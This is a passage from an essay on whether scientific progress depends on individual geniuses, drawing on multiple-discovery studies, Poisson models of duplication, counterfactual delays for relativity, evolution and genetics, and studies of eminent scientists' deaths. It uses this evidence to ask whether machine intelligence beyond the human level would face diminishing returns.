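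In 1935, at 56, Einstein published a paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that physicists still cite for its puzzle about distant particles in quantum mechanics. He evidently hadn't lost his ability, yet it got him nowhere in his search for a unified theory. Part of the reason may be that physicists then knew little about the forces inside the atomic nucleus, which any such theory would have to include. A thousand years of thought might not have replaced the missing experiments, though a copy of Einstein running today would have their results.

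4 gravitons also explains how Aaronson's conclusion could still hold. Many physicists working over a century produced the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, which Einstein alone might never have produced in a hundred years. If the machine simulated a population of scientists and replaced those who got stuck with new ones, it could keep making progress. That would take much more computing power, but none of the simulated minds would have to be better than Einstein's.

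### Beyond the observed range

The evidence from the Olympiad and the study of precocious children counts against a threshold at 120. It is much weaker evidence about minds beyond the human range, because there are so few people near the top to project a trend from. The tests also have a top score, and a contestant who gets 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad might have been able to solve much harder problems.

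Returns to ability that are steep among people could flatten soon above the best human level. Part of the benefit of being the best comes from beating rivals to a discovery, and a machine with no rivals wouldn't get that part. It might also solve the remaining problems that need only more ability, and then have to wait for new data.

Inferring a ceiling from flat returns would be equally risky. Extra ability may achieve little in a person whose colleagues can't follow her reasoning, but more in a machine that works with copies of itself. Some problems may also be solvable only well above IQ 180, in which case returns would look flat across the whole human range and then rise.

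A machine may also differ from humans in kind, so we may not be able to infer how capable it could be from differences among people. For example, AI Impacts estimates that the fastest sprinters run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre ones, but we couldn't use that figure to work out a motorcycle's top speed.

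## What multiple independent discovery shows about individual genius

If two people make the same discovery independently, the world would still have had it if one of them hadn't made it. Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. If Bell had taken up other work, people would probably have had Gray's telephone instead. For about a century, sociologists have used cases like this to argue that progress doesn't depend on particular geniuses.

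### The first big list

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had apparently made independently. According to Kevin Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Six men, for example, claimed to have been the first to run a railway on electricity. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions in general are inevitable once their preconditions are in place, and don't depend on any one inventor.

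According to *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn accepted that inventions often come from people of superior mental ability. But a large population always contains some very able people, so he looked to the stock of existing knowledge to explain why inventions appear when they do. Genius can still matter in this account, as long as more than one person has the ability to make the invention.

### Merton's account of genius

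In 1961 Merton reported on 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber, and he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought most single discoveries would have been multiples if the first discoverer had not published. Once a result is in print, others working towards it usually stop, and their unfinished work leaves no trace.

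Secret discoveries can test this, because nobody gives up on a problem over a solution they haven't heard of. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist and chemist, kept many of his results to himself, and other scientists later made the same discoveries independently. That is good evidence for Merton's view, though it comes from one unusual man's work.

Merton's claim is generally hard to test, because a duplicate discovery counts in its favour, and if no one finds a duplicate, he can say that publication of the first discovery prevented it. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports the objection that the theory doesn't account for discoveries that only one person made. But those discoveries aren't necessarily evidence of genius. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley argues that inventions with only one inventor often came from accidents or experimental errors.

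Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, rejects both the view that all basic advances depend on geniuses and the view that science would have gone much the same without them. He thought other people would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them, so a genius is "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists".

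As one example, Merton went through about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's 661 scientific papers and found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made. There were 30 of these people. Some are now obscure, but they included Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh, who were about as eminent as Kelvin, so the example doesn't show that 30 ordinary physicists could have replaced him. It also leaves out any discoveries that only Kelvin made.

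A discovery can have several discoverers and still be out of reach for nearly everyone. Suppose four exceptional people work on a problem, each with an even chance of solving it, along with 1,000 others who each have one chance in 100,000. At least two people will solve it about 69% of the time, so historians will usually record a multiple discovery. Without the four exceptional people, the chance of anyone solving it would be only about 1%.

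Merton acknowledged that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified very well, because historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many people tried and failed. He warned funding agencies that paying only one team to work on each problem, to avoid duplication, might leave the problem unsolved. Duplication can also help after a discovery, since scientists often overlook a new result until someone finds it again.

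### Apples and pickers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that a pattern much like Merton's could arise by chance. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grab one at random, some apples end up in several hands and others in none. The apples are possible discoveries and the people are scientists.

If each apple attracts m pickers on average, the share of apples with exactly k pickers is close to the Poisson distribution:

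share = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m, the average number of pickers per apple, is 1 because there are as many people as apples. About 36.8% of the apples, or e^(−1), have no pickers, another 36.8% have one, 18.4% have two, and 6.1% have three. So out of 1,000 possible discoveries, nobody makes about 368, one person makes each of another 368, and two or more people make each of the remaining 264.

That total happens to equal the number of cases in Merton's study, so the two are easy to compare. The last column of the table shows what happens if 25 of the discoveries attract an average of five people each and the other 975 attract an average of 0.95.

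| Number of discoverers | Price's model | Merton's cases | Model with 25 popular discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown | 377 |
| One | 368 | Not counted | 359 |
| Two | 184 | 179 | 172 |
| Three | 61 | 51 | 57 |
| Four | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 | 10 |

Price's model fits well only up to four discoverers. It predicts about one discovery with six or more, whereas Merton counted 11. The model in the last column fits much better, which suggests that a few problems attract far more people than the rest. However, other assumptions might fit just as well, and Merton may have been more likely to hear of a discovery that many people had claimed.

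The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who studied these distributions from the late 1970s, pointed out that a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable. In Price's model, chance alone produces both multiple and single discoveries. Every apple starts with the same chance of being picked, and some happen to have only one picker. A single discovery therefore doesn't prove that its discoverer had a rare gift.

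If discoveries were close to inevitable, multiples would be much more common. Discoveries can be modeled as apples on a tree, with each researcher picking one at random. For each apple to have a 95% chance of being picked, there would have to be about three pickers per apple, and multiple discoveries would then outnumber single ones by more than five to one. With one picker per apple, 368 of every 1,000 apples are picked once, 264 are picked more than once, and the remaining 368 are never picked.

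In the model, about 632 of the 1,000 pickers share their apple with someone else, so most scientists are replaceable, in the sense that science would lose nothing if any one of them were absent. But 368 of the 632 apples picked have only one picker, so most discoveries do depend on one person. That person needn't be exceptional, because all the pickers in the model are equally able.

Real scientists are not equally able, and we can't tell from Merton's counts how much their differences matter. The number of people who solve a problem can follow roughly the same distribution whether thousands of people each have a small chance of success or a few dozen very able people each have a larger one. The apple-picking model also allows only one round of picking, although someone might come back the next year for the apples that were left.

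### Who discovered the conservation of energy?

Merton's counts depend on what he and Barber treated as the same discovery, which can be hard to decide. The law of conservation of energy, under which energy can change form but its total stays the same, is a disputed case. Ogburn and Thomas credited it to Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding, Helmholtz and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin), all in the 1840s.

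These men came to the subject in very different ways. Mayer was a ship's doctor who noticed in the East Indies that the blood in sailors' veins was unusually red. He inferred that their bodies were burning less food because they needed less heat in the tropics, and this led him to think about how heat and work are related. In 1842 he calculated from data on gases that warming water by 1°C takes as much energy as lifting it about 365 metres. Joule measured the same quantity in Manchester by using falling weights to turn a paddle in water, and eventually got about 424 metres, close to the modern figure of 427.

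Colding, a Danish engineer, believed on philosophical grounds that the forces of nature could not perish, and he tested the idea by measuring the heat from friction. Helmholtz worked out a mathematical theory that also covered electricity and magnetism.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that the simultaneous discoveries of energy conservation were not really the same discovery. He considered twelve people who had come up with some part of the idea and found only partial similarities between most of their papers. In his view, the experiments and concepts behind the law appeared in quick succession, and physicists put them together afterwards.

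The five men on the list were also not all independent. Helmholtz knew of Joule's experiments and cited them in 1847. Thomson heard Joule speak in Oxford that year and at first doubted that he was right. Ogburn and Thomas also counted much the same episode twice, because they listed Mayer and Joule again in a separate case for the mechanical equivalent of heat, the quantity both men worked out.

Most of these objections don't affect whether physics needed Mayer. If he had stayed at home, physics would still have had Joule's measurements and Helmholtz's mathematics. But the more precisely we describe a discovery, the fewer people turn out to have made it. It is less obvious who else would have done Helmholtz's part in 1847, because nobody else on the list had produced anything comparable.

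Some discoveries count as duplicates even under a strict definition. *Re-inventing Willis* lists rediscoveries of several mathematical models and laws, and treats two as the same only if the mathematical approach was also the same. One of the models is the branching process, in which each member of a population leaves a random number of descendants. Mathematicians first described it in the 1840s, and at least six other individuals or groups had rediscovered it by 1944, including people studying surnames, genes and nuclear chain reactions.

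### Other problems with the list

Several other cases in Ogburn and Thomas's list look doubtful. They listed Galileo among the people who claimed the telescope, but he built his after hearing about a Dutch one. They credited Robert Boyle with phosphorus, although he had seen a sample and had a hint that it came from the human body. They also paired Archimedes with Simon Stevin for a principle of hydrostatics, though Stevin lived some 1,800 years later and had studied Archimedes.

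The list also includes the theory that the skull is made of modified vertebrae, which Johann Wolfgang von Goethe and Lorenz Oken both proposed and anatomists later rejected. Two people can therefore reach the same wrong conclusion because they share a background and assumptions.

Scientists' own accounts may not settle whether they worked independently, because many care deeply about having been first. Merton noticed that when a biographer says a scientist had no interest in priority, the scientist is often fighting over it a few pages later. For example, the surgeon William Halsted's biographer called him indifferent to priority, but about 20 pages later includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated a colleague's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years.

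### How often do scientists duplicate each other?

Even an accurate list of multiple discoveries wouldn't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to count both kinds.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said that someone else had published their result first at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If scientists are halfway through a project on average, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5%. The two answers are consistent, since someone who carried out 40 projects, each with that risk, would have a 64% chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

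Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data for structural biology. Biologists who work out a protein's structure normally send it to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had finished the same work independently, including those that published second. They would have missed any team that gave up before submitting a structure.

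The table adds results from three other groups of researchers.

| What the researchers counted | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| Papers in the PubMed medical database | About 0.03% |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

The figure for technical terms is probably too high, because it includes cases where one author used a new term in two papers. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The PubMed figure is too low, because Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together, and this method only works for papers with enough citations. The patent figure comes from disputes over who invented something first, which the US patent office used to settle, so it misses duplicates that didn't lead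 to a dispute.

Duplicates are far rarer in all these data than in Price's model, where they make up 264 of the 632 discoveries, or 42%. To lower that share to 2.9%, the model would need an average of about 0.06 discoverers per possible discovery instead of one. Of 1,000 possible discoveries, about 943 would have no discoverer in the period, 55 would have one, and only one or two would have several.

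This makes Merton's claim about all discoveries look doubtful, but it could still be true of the important ones. Protein structures that more than one team discovered received 26 citations on average in the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of related proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical group. Lemley says surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at about the same time. That is compatible with the low rate for patents, because most patents aren't for significant technologies. But the surveys he relies on may overrepresent cases with a famous dispute.

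Clancy concludes that duplication is probably common when people can see in advance that a discovery will be important, and much less common otherwise. If he is right, the hardest scientists to replace may be those who work on problems whose importance nobody else has noticed. We can't tell from the rate of duplication whether they do this through exceptional judgement or just by being stubborn and lucky.

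### A search through 40 million papers

Citations offer a way to look for duplicate discoveries on a much larger scale. In 1961, Eugene Garfield came across an article by Merton on genius while developing the Science Citation Index, a record of which papers cite which. Garfield (2004) recalls in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* that one aim of the index was to help scientists find or avoid accidental duplication.

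Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citations from over 40 million journal articles to test Merton's theory. They looked for papers that had displaced earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing what it was based on. Their measure is:

D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If 80 papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 50 cite only the references, D is (80 − 20) ÷ (80 + 20 + 50), or 0.4. The highest possible score is 1, and most papers score close to zero.

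Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They identified each paper's most-cited reference, and when several papers had displaced the same reference, they counted those papers as a multiple discovery. The group sizes had a long tail, with more large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. In Price's model, ten or more people would make the same discovery only about once in nine million cases. Li and colleagues found similar long tails in Merton's 264 cases, in 1,434 cases that Simonton collected over ten years, and in 880 from the Protein Data Bank.

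They conclude that Price's kind of model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability. The first conclusion is well supported and agrees with the excess of large groups in Merton's own counts. But the second doesn't follow. We would expect a long tail if some problems attract crowds, and a crowd around one problem doesn't mean anyone is working on another.

It is also doubtful that their measure identifies papers that made the same discovery. They compare displacement to light bulbs replacing candles, but gas lamps also replaced candles, and the gas lamp and the light bulb are different inventions. Two papers could likewise displace the same reference by answering different questions about it, and one might have appeared years later and built on the other.

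The main check was whether a displacing paper was in the same field as its most-cited reference. It was 62% of the time, compared with about 1.5% if fields were assigned at random. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so ordinary papers would have been a better comparison than random assignment. The fields are also very broad. Only 292 cover all of science, and "molecular biology" is one of them. Most importantly, the check compares each paper with the work it displaced, not with the other papers that are supposed to contain the same discovery.

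Li and colleagues give the structure of DNA as one example of independent discovery. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Li and colleagues say that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling rejected the same model and proposed the double helix independently. But Watson and Crick had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work and some of her measurements before they finished their model. Franklin and Gosling's paper also lacked the pairing of chemical bases that suggests how DNA copies itself.

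In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in formal logic, whether it is provable. Turing had worked out his proof before he learned of Church's, and he used a different method. Mathematicians would therefore have had the result even if one of them had never worked on it. But both were among the ablest logicians of the century, so the case doesn't show that a less able person would have found it.

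## How long discoveries would have waited without their discoverers

We can't tell how long the world would have waited for a discovery without its discoverers just from knowing whether one person or several made it. Estimates of this delay range from a few weeks to half a century or more.

### Estimating a delay

The unfinished work of rivals is one kind of evidence. Philip Ball's *If Not Darwin, Who?*, in Nautilus, describes Rosalind Franklin's notebooks from early 1953. A few weeks before Watson and Crick showed her their model of DNA, she had realised that the molecule was a double helix and that each strand could act as a template for the other. Crick and the biochemist Aaron Klug, who studied the notebooks, agreed that she would have solved the structure, though more gradually. That suggests a delay of months, or perhaps a year or two. But it is easy to read too much into old notes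 when we know the answer, and someone who seems close to a discovery may never make it.

Later discoveries by people who hadn't heard of the first one are better evidence. Secret, lost and neglected results provide the clearest cases:

| Result | First discovery | Later discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The RSA method of encryption | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
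| How the force between electric charges weakens with distance | Henry Cavendish, 1773 | Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, 1785 | 12 years |
| The laws of heredity in peas | Gregor Mendel, 1866 | Three botanists, 1900 | 34 years |
| Electric current is proportional to voltage | Cavendish, 1781 | Georg Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |
| Some formulas in Srinivasa Ramanujan's last notebook | 1919–20 | Still new to mathematicians in 1976 | Over 50 years |

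Cocks worked for British intelligence, which kept his method secret until 1997. Ramanujan's notebook lay in a Cambridge library until the mathematician George Andrews came across it.

A long gap can mean that few people were looking for the discovery, rather than that the problem was hard. Cavendish compared electric currents partly by the strength of the shocks they gave him. The battery, which supplies a steady current, didn't exist until 1800, so few people before then had the means or a reason to look for Ohm's law. Hardly anyone was looking for Ramanujan's formulas either.

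Ordinary multiple discoveries have the opposite problem, because they make delays look too short. As Merton noted, publication usually stops rivals, so historians see a second discovery only if it came before the news did. Suppose the news takes a year to spread. Without it, someone else would make the discovery after d years on average, with the same chance in every year. Then:

share of discoveries with a duplicate = 1 − e^(−1/d)

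| Average delay without the discoverer | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% |
| 5 years | 18% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 30 years | 3% |
| 100 years | 1% |

Every recorded gap in this model is under a year, even when the true delay averages a century. If 2–3% of research projects have a duplicate, as Clancy estimates, the average delay would be about 30 to 50 years. But the real chance of a discovery varies from year to year, since new instruments can suddenly make it easy. A few projects that attract crowds of researchers may also have very short delays, while many others have very long ones.

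### Special relativity

In 1895, ten years before Einstein published special relativity, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz introduced a "local time" for moving objects:

local time = t − vx/c²

Here t is ordinary time, v is the object's speed, x is the distance along its direction of travel, and c is the speed of light. If two places 300,000 kilometres apart move at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, their local times differ by a ten-thousandth of a second.

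Lorentz thought of local time as a mathematical convenience. In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained that moving observers would get this time if they set their clocks by light signals. By the summer of 1905 he had corrected and completed Lorentz's equations. But both men still believed in the ether, a substance that supposedly filled space and carried light, and in a true time measured by clocks at rest in it. Einstein did without the ether and treated every steadily moving observer's time as equally valid.

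Einstein wrote near the end of his life that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905. His biographer Walter Isaacson thinks it would have taken at least ten more years without Einstein, because Lorentz and Poincaré didn't make the same leap even after they could read Einstein's paper.

The mathematician Hermann Minkowski was another candidate. The physicist Max Born recalled that Einstein's paper had shocked Minkowski, who had independently reached the same conclusion about time but wanted to work out the mathematics before publishing. If Born's memory was right, the delay without Einstein might have been only a year or two.

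The disagreement is partly about what counts as the discovery. Lorentz's completed theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so physicists could have used the equations for years without giving up the ether. Without Einstein, the equations would have arrived with almost no delay, but his understanding of time might have taken much longer.

### General relativity and light quanta

General relativity would more likely have waited a long time without Einstein. In 1907 he noticed that a person in a closed box couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Over the next eight years he developed this into a theory in which mass curves space and time.

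The mathematician David Hilbert submitted a paper on general relativity on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein submitted his final equations. But Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer and built on it. Historians dispute whether Hilbert's original version contained the final equations, because part of the surviving proofs is missing. Hilbert could probably have supplied the last step within weeks, but we can infer little from this about how long the earlier steps would have taken without Einstein.

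The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked more independently. He published a theory of gravity in 1912 and improved it the next year. It was consistent with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's, but it didn't involve the same curving of space and time, and it gets two measurements wrong:

| Measurement | Observed | General relativity | Nordström's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory can't explain, in arcseconds per century | 43 forwards | 43 forwards | 7 backwards |
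| Bending of starlight that passes the edge of the Sun, in arcseconds | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1859, so they would have had a reason to doubt Nordström's theory. But they might still have kept the theory for a long time and blamed the anomaly on matter they couldn't see.

Ball suggests that Minkowski could have found general relativity, perhaps with Hilbert's help. Minkowski introduced the idea of four-dimensional spacetime and was already thinking about gravity in 1907, but he died suddenly in 1909 at 44. For him to have replaced Einstein, he would also have had to live longer.

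By the 1960s, physicists such as Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg had also shown how to reach Einstein's equations by a quite different route, starting from the quantum theory of particles. They already knew the equations, so this is only rough evidence that the delay would have been at most about 50 years. Leopold Infeld, who worked with Einstein in the 1930s, recalled that Einstein agreed others would soon have found special relativity but doubted that anyone would yet have found the general theory.

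The delay for light quanta would probably have been somewhere in between. In 1900 Max Planck had assumed that matter gives out energy in fixed amounts, but he treated this mainly as a way to make his equations work. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light itself comes in packets. J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron, had suggested in 1903 that light's energy might be concentrated in small regions, but he had no formula linking the energy of each packet to the light's frequency.

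In 1923 Arthur Compton and Peter Debye independently explained why X-rays lose energy when they bounce off electrons, which is hard to understand unless X-rays arrive in packets. Both men knew of Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets. If somebody would have reached that idea from the X-ray results without him, it would have come roughly 18 years later.

### Natural selection

Charles Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 but didn't publish it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing a very similar theory, and their friends presented work by both men in London that July. Wallace could still have published his essay at about the same time without Darwin. Darwin was already writing a long book on the subject, so he would probably have published within a few years even if Wallace had never lived.

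Publishing an idea doesn't guarantee that people will accept it. Darwin had spent 20 years collecting evidence and could point to animal breeders, who change a breed by choosing which animals reproduce. Wallace had neither that evidence nor Darwin's reputation. Their theories also differed, and the biographers Adrian Desmond and James Moore think Darwin partly read his own ideas into Wallace's essay.

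The idea of natural selection might have made little difference on its own. William Wells had already used it to explain human skin colours in 1813, and Patrick Matthew had described it in 1831 in an appendix to a book about timber for ships. Neither developed it much further, and hardly anyone noticed.

It is harder to say what would have happened without both Darwin and Wallace. Ball couldn't think of a likely replacement, so he asked James Lennox, a historian and philosopher of science. Lennox thought it equally plausible that a very different theory of evolution would have won. The historian Peter Bowler argues in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) that biologists would still have accepted evolution in the nineteenth century but would not have adopted natural selection until the twentieth, which would be a delay of roughly half a century.

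### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones. All the offspring had round seeds. When he let those plants fertilise themselves, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

Mendel explained the ratio by supposing that each plant has two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one at random. If R stands for round and w for wrinkled, a plant with one of each can produce RR, Rw, wR or ww. The first three combinations give round seeds because one R is enough to make a seed round, so the expected ratio is 3 to 1.

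Darwin had obtained data similar to Mendel's without seeing what they meant. He crossed two kinds of snapdragon, and the second generation included 88 plants of one kind and 37 of the other. With so few plants, chance could easily explain why the ratio wasn't closer to 3 to 1. Mendel's advantage over Darwin was partly that he counted many more plants and looked for a simple rule behind the numbers.

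Biologists largely ignored Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all reported similar results. Mendel was therefore 34 years ahead of other biologists, but since hardly anyone used his discovery before 1900, the world might have learned about heredity at much the same time without him.

How much Mendel's absence would have delayed genetics depends on whether the botanists who rediscovered his laws really worked independently. Correns had taken notes on Mendel's paper in 1896, and historians disagree about when de Vries read it. Without the paper, they might have needed a few more years to interpret their results. If other biologists had understood Mendel in 1866, his absence would have caused a much longer delay. The delay therefore depends on how other people respond to a discovery as well as on how far ahead the discoverer is.

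### Was anyone else close to information theory?

People who look for discoveries far ahead of their time often suggest the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. One of its results is the maximum rate at which a noisy channel, such as a telephone line, can carry information reliably:

capacity in bits per second = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second.

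Norbert Wiener and several engineers published formulas similar to Shannon's in the same year. They built on important ideas from Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, who had studied the limits of telegraph and telephone lines in the 1920s.

Shannon, however, proved something much stronger about the formula, which is that at any rate below the capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Before that, it was natural to think that fewer errors would always require a slower message or a stronger signal. His colleague Richard Hamming was already inventing codes that corrected errors, but nobody else seems to have been close to Shannon's proof.

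There is therefore good reason to think the theorem would have been long delayed, but little reason to think the formula would have been. Even for the theorem, we can't tell whether the delay would have been five years or thirty. Mathematicians and engineers were rapidly taking up the subject after the war, and once Shannon's paper appeared, they had little reason to look for their own proof.

### Replacing one genius with another

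Ball noticed that the most obvious replacement for a genius is usually another genius. He chooses Christiaan Huygens, a Dutch mathematician and astronomer, to replace Newton as the discoverer of the laws of motion. For special relativity, he replaces Einstein with James Clerk Maxwell, who explained light as an electromagnetic wave, supposing Maxwell had not died at 48.

He thinks Johannes Kepler would have put the Sun at the centre of the planets if Copernicus hadn't. That would have meant waiting about 60 years, from 1543 until the early seventeenth century. The wait may have been even longer, because Kepler learned about Copernicus's system from his university teacher.

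Ball admits that his choices may reflect a selection effect. We know about Huygens and Maxwell because of their other great discoveries, while we may never have heard of an ordinary scientist who could have made this one. But Lorentz and Poincaré, who had every opportunity to reach Einstein's view of time, were exceptional too.

If Ball is right, how long a discovery has to wait depends on how many exceptional people are working on the problem. Suppose n people could make a discovery, and each has a chance p of making it in any year. When p is small, the average wait is about:

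wait = 1 ÷ (n × p)

With five such people and a 4% chance each, the wait is about five years. With only one, it is 25 years.

### Would a replacement have found the same theory?

All these estimates assume that someone would eventually have made the same discovery, but philosophers of science disagree about this. Inevitabilists hold that any successful investigation of a question must eventually reach much the same answer. The physicist Sheldon Glashow, for example, thought that intelligent aliens would explain exploding stars and the structure of protons the same way we do. Contingentists hold that science could have been just as successful with different theories that were not just translations of ours.

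Inevitabilists can ask their opponents to produce such a theory. In 1994 the philosopher of physics James Cushing gave an example from quantum mechanics. In the standard theory, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Other physicists criticised the idea and he dropped it, but David Bohm revived it in 1952. For ordinary quantum experiments, Bohm's version makes the same predictions as the standard theory. Cushing argued that this version could have become the standard theory if events in the 1920s had gone differently.

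Both theories use the same equation for the wave, so an inevitabilist can reply that only the interpretation differs. But different interpretations can lead scientists to ask different questions. Bohm's work led John Bell to investigate whether distant particles can influence each other, the subject of an important theorem he published in 1964.

Contingentists have few other examples as good as this one. They can fairly reply that a rival to modern physics might need thousands of people to work on it for decades, and nobody funds that. But this reply leaves their claim almost impossible to test.

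Anyone who correctly works out the structure of DNA will find a double helix, but a broad explanatory theory leaves more room for alternatives. Lennox thinks biologists might have reached today's understanding of evolution without having a theory like the one in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In that case, no one else would ever have made Darwin's discovery, but biology might have lost very little.

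### What happens when leading scientists die

Economists have tried to avoid imagined histories by studying what happened when scientists died. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 eminent US life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003. Their average age at death was 57, and each had about 47 co-authors in the study.

The researchers compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent collaborators had not died. The two groups had published at similar rates before the deaths. Afterwards, the bereaved co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Across 47 people, the loss roughly equals the output of two to four scientists.

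The fall was larger among co-authors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's. It was not significantly larger among close or recent collaborators, although we would expect a larger fall among them if the main problem were a gap in the team. Nor was it larger when the scientist had good connections to the main funding agency. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

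The wider field can respond very differently. Planck once wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 leading life scientists who died while still active in research. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had recently worked, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

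After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators in the subfield fell by 20.7%, compared with the other subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, but that could have been due to chance. Among the people who had never worked with the scientist, the increase was largest for the papers that later received the most citations:

| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
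|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are small enough to be due to chance. Many of the new papers came from people outside the subfield, who worked on its central questions but used more recent ideas and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's work.

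Very few of the 452 scientists had the control over grants or journals needed to block newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The increase was smaller where the scientist's collaborators still influenced research funding.

So an eminent scientist's presence can delay some discoveries as well as speed up others. But the newcomers didn't publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers in other fields. What those fields lost is unknown. Most of the effect came from the deaths of younger scientists, so the main cause wasn't old professors making way for new ideas.

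### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some universities lost none. The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to study what happened to the people and departments left behind.

Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2009) covers all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found that losing colleagues in the same department had little effect on how much a scientist published, but losing co-authors reduced it. This agrees with the American evidence that a connection in ideas matters most.

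Waldinger (2016, *Bombs, brains, and science*) compared how losing scientists and losing buildings to Allied bombing affected the output of university departments. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by only 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would move it to about the 48th. Bombed departments recovered, but the effect of losing scientists persisted.

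This is good evidence that departments struggle to replace able scientists, but it doesn't measure any delay to discoveries worldwide, because many of those dismissed continued their research abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry in which German Jewish refugees had worked.

### The discoveries that never came

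The studies of deaths and dismissals count papers, citations, grants and patents, so they can't show which discoveries were never made. A subfield might publish 5% more papers after a scientist's death and still lack an idea that would have transformed it. Comparing it with other subfields wouldn't reveal the loss, because nobody knows what the missing idea was.

They also provide little evidence about people as exceptional as Einstein. The scientists in the larger study of deaths came from a group that made up about 5% of their profession, and an average over 452 of them could hide a huge loss from one or two. Half of them died at 61 or older, when many had probably already made their main discoveries. If Einstein had died at 61, in 1940, physics would still have had relativity, and an economist might have found a small fall in his co-authors' output and a few newcomers working on unified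 theories.

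## What the history of discovery implies about a ceiling

If physicists would have had special relativity within about ten years without Einstein, a mind greater than Einstein's might seem to have little to add. In steps, the argument is:

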